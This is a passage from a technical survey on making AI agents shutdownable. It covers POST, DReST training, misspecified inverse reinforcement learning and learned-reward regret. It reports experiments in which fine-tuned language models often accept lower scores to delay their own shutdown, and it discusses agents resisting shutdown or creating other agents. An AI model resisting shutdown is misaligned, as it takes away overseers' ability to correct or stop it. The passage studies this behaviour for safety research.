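A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Suppose the delivery robot can deliver two or four parcels before a noon shutdown, or three or six before an evening one. Under POST, it always picks four over two and six over three, but chooses at random between four by noon and six by evening. It would still choose at random if it could deliver 600 parcels by evening. Unlike indifference, this lack of preference remains however much either option improves. It also doesn't depend on the agent having a good goal, so the argument is meant to cover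 even an agent that wants only to make paperclips.

Outside a simple test, an agent cannot choose its shutdown time with certainty. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule for uncertain cases called Neutrality+. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it for two options, X and Y, that give a positive probability to each length in the same finite set L. The agent always chooses X over Y if

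Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where each sum runs over the lengths l in L, and u(X | l) is the utility of X if shutdown comes after l steps. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. The agent therefore behaves roughly like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot influence when it shuts down. (The scale of u can give some lengths more weight than others, but the weights stay fixed whatever the agent does.)

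### Training for neutrality

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and his collaborators use a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent repeats the same task several times without being able to remember which lengths it chose before. Its reward in round i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here c is the agent's score on the task, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, choosing the same length a third time in a row multiplies the reward by 0.9, while switching in the third round multiplies it by 1.11. An agent with no memory cannot alternate on purpose, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do the task as well as possible.

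The expected total falls gradually as the agent's choice between lengths moves away from even odds. Over 32 rounds, an agent that always performs perfectly for its chosen length expects a total of 32.7 with even odds, 32.2 with odds of 60 to 40, 30.6 with 70 to 30, and 15.9 if it always chooses the same length. An agent within 2 per cent of the maximum in a given task must therefore choose nearly evenly in that task.

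The experiments measure two quantities. Usefulness is the average share of the best possible score that the agent achieves, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length,

−Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

which, for two lengths, is 1 at even odds and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. In 2025, Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, found that simple agents learned to be useful and neutral when moving around a small grid. Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks, which collected coins on grids and could press a button to delay shutdown. On 200 test grids with layouts that did not occur in training, agents trained with two standard algorithms had a usefulness of 0.74 and a neutrality of 0.75 and 0.77. Agents with an ordinary reward had a usefulness of 0.67 and 0.64 and a neutrality of zero.

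The results for language models have changed. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported that one fine-tuned model scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality. A later summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported scores of 1.00 on both measures for two models. On 7 October 2026, the team reported that the order of the options had partly caused some of these results. A model that tends to pick the first option can appear neutral if the order varies. The corrected version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses larger models, randomises the order and lets the models reason before they answer.

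It also includes a harder test, in which the models can accept lower scores to influence when they shut down. In one prompt, the model's task is to write a case brief. It has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, with a score of 9. Writing a "runtime-management script" changes the chances to 25 and 75 per cent, but takes time away from the brief, which reduces the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent would refuse to write it, because it lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late. In a second version of the test, the expected gain is always small, between 0.25 and 0.6 points.

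| Model | Neutrality after DReST | Usefulness after DReST | Pays to delay shutdown: ordinary reward | Pays: DReST | Pays for a small gain: ordinary reward | Pays for a small gain: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.995 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 0.998 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 0.990 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 0.993 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

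The neutrality scores understate how neutral the models are, because the researchers estimated them from only eight answers per prompt. With that few answers, a policy with exactly even odds would average only about 0.90. DReST training also reduced paying in every model. General randomness does not easily explain this, because the models still took actions that lowered both the expected score and the score at each length in only 3 to 8 per cent of answers. Randomness alone also cannot push a rate below 50 per cent from above it, and Qwen3-14B's rate was 62 per cent before any fine-tuning.

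Yet all four models accepted a loss to delay shutdown in most of their answers on the main test. The usefulness scores also need qualifying because, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, Cullen and colleagues measure performance relative to the length of the trajectory. Suppose a model can score at most 5 before an early shutdown or 9 before a late one. If it chooses between these with even odds, it averages 7 and still has a usefulness of 1.

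### What near-neutrality guarantees

Thornley's theorem assumes that agents satisfy POST exactly, but his definition of preference makes it hard to say what this means for a network. Under that definition, an agent that picks the longer trajectory 999 times in 1,000 lacks a preference, just like one that picks it half the time. A language model that samples its answers gives every option some probability, so on a strict reading of the definition it would lack all preferences, including those between same-length trajectories that the second part of POST requires.

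A graded version of the condition is more informative. Suppose an agent chooses by a weighted average of two scores. One gives each shutdown time a fixed weight, as a neutral agent does. The other is the ordinary expected score, which receives a weight of κ. Let an action lower the task score by d whenever shutdown comes, and move a probability s from an early shutdown to a late one that scores g more. The agent takes the action if

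κ > d / (s · g)

For the runtime-management script, d is 2, s is 0.4 and g is 6, so κ has to exceed 0.83, and even a roughly neutral agent would refuse. If the script lowered the scores by only 0.1, the threshold would be 0.04, and a slight departure from neutrality would be enough to change the agent's decision. Near-neutrality therefore protects well against resistance to shutdown only when that resistance lowers the scores substantially.

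Even perfect neutrality does not rule out resisting shutdown when resistance has no downside. If resisting improves the score at every length, Neutrality+ requires the agent to resist. The safety argument therefore needs evidence that resistance has a downside, just as Carey's indifferent machine permits shutdown only if avoiding the button has one. In a discussion of the corrected results, a reply on the team's behalf acknowledged a related limit, that POST alone does not stop an agent from creating other agents if this helps at every length. It added that the agent would not give anything up to hide them, so people would probably notice.

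On this graded model, the language models' choices also look much less neutral than their neutrality scores suggest. They often wrote the expensive kind of script, which requires a high κ. Evidently, a language model can choose randomly between two certain shutdown times without being neutral when the times are uncertain. The average scores can also hide variation between tasks. A neutrality of 0.75 could come from odds of 79 to 21 in every task, or from even odds in three-quarters of the tasks and a fixed choice in the rest.

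### Inferring a goal with the wrong model of rationality

Developers might infer a policy's goal from its behaviour, instead of designing an agent's preferences, and check that the goal is harmless. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal by assuming a behavioural model, a rule connecting rewards to choices. Bellot and colleagues proved that observed choices do not always determine how a policy will behave in a new environment, even if this rule is correct. An incorrect rule can also make the inferred reward wrong.

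Some errors, such as a wrong noise level, are mild. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short cut 88 per cent of the time, and the observer applies the earlier noise model with a noise level of 5. The observer then infers that the short cut has an advantage of 10. If the noise level is really 10, the true advantage is 20, but the observer still knows which road the robot prefers. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), prove that this kind of inference tolerates a wrong noise level. They also find that the usual behavioural models do not tolerate a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of how the environment responds to actions.

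A small error in the discount rate can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a robot values a hospital delivery at 10 and a school delivery at 6. It can complete the school delivery now or the hospital delivery 52 steps later, and it discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step. The hospital delivery is now worth 10 × 0.99⁵² = 5.93, so the robot chooses the school. An observer who assumes no discounting concludes that the robot values the school delivery at least as much as the hospital one. The assumed rate is off by only one percentage point per step, but the error compounds over the delay. A developer who relied on the inferred values would wrongly expect the robot to choose the school when both deliveries take equally long.

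In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. One reason is that a policy may be close to random. If the robot takes the short cut 50.5 per cent of the time, a drop of one percentage point reverses the preference that the observer infers. If it takes the short cut 88 per cent of the time, the same drop hardly matters.

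Leaving the behavioural model completely open does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a policy that perfectly maximises a reward R also perfectly minimises −R. Someone who assumes nothing about the agent's competence therefore cannot tell from the policy alone whether the agent's goal is R or −R.

### Low reward error and high regret

Developers can also learn a reward function from human judgements and train a new policy to maximise it. They usually test the learned reward by its average error on examples like those used to fit it. Lukas Fluri and colleagues, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error above zero, some realistic distributions of training data allow high regret.

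Suppose the delivery robot's training data include a third option, driving across a field, with a frequency of 0.001. The true reward for this option is 0, but the learned reward is 1. The learned rewards for the short cut and the main road are exactly right, at 0.7 and 0.6. The average error across the training data is therefore 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward drives across the field every time, with a regret of 0.7. The same overstatement would not have this effect if the true reward for crossing the field were −0.5, because the learned reward would then be 0.5, below the short cut's 0.7.

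In a single choice like this one, the regret of a policy that maximises the learned reward is at most

average error / lowest training frequency

which here is 0.001/0.001 = 1. To guarantee a regret below 0.05, the developer would need an average error below 0.00005. The conclusion does weaken gradually as the average error grows, but at a rate of 1,000 to 1. For a language model, whose possible answers include many with minute probabilities, the rate is so steep that the bound is useless in practice.

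A penalty for moving away from the reference policy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reference policy takes the field with probability 0.001 and the short cut otherwise. The penalised optimum then takes the field 2 per cent of the time at a penalty strength of 0.1, 29 per cent at 0.05 and 96 per cent at 0.03. Fluri and colleagues prove that low error can coincide with high regret under this kind of penalty as well.

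### Varying the premises by realistic amounts

These cases suggest a general test for a result about an ideal agent. The developer lists the result's premises, estimates how far the real system could depart from each, and recalculates the result with departures of that size. The result must keep its sign and remain large enough to be useful. If deferring is still better but only by 0.01, for example, a little noise in the policy will make the system act alone almost half the time.

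The estimates have to come from the situations in which people will use the system. The gap Qian and He measured for one language model was about twenty times as large on recent competition problems as on school mathematics. They also found that further training towards the intended values can reduce such gaps but does not eliminate them, so assuming a departure of zero is unrealistic.

As with the medical AI, an analysis also has to vary the premises together. In the parcel example, the robot's margin for deferring is 4 if it correctly estimates p at 0.6 and its supervisor never errs. The margin falls to 1.5 if the robot overestimates p at 0.85, or to 2 if the supervisor instead errs 20 per cent of the time. With both departures, the margin is 10 × (1 − 0.85 − 0.2) = −0.5, so the robot acts without asking.
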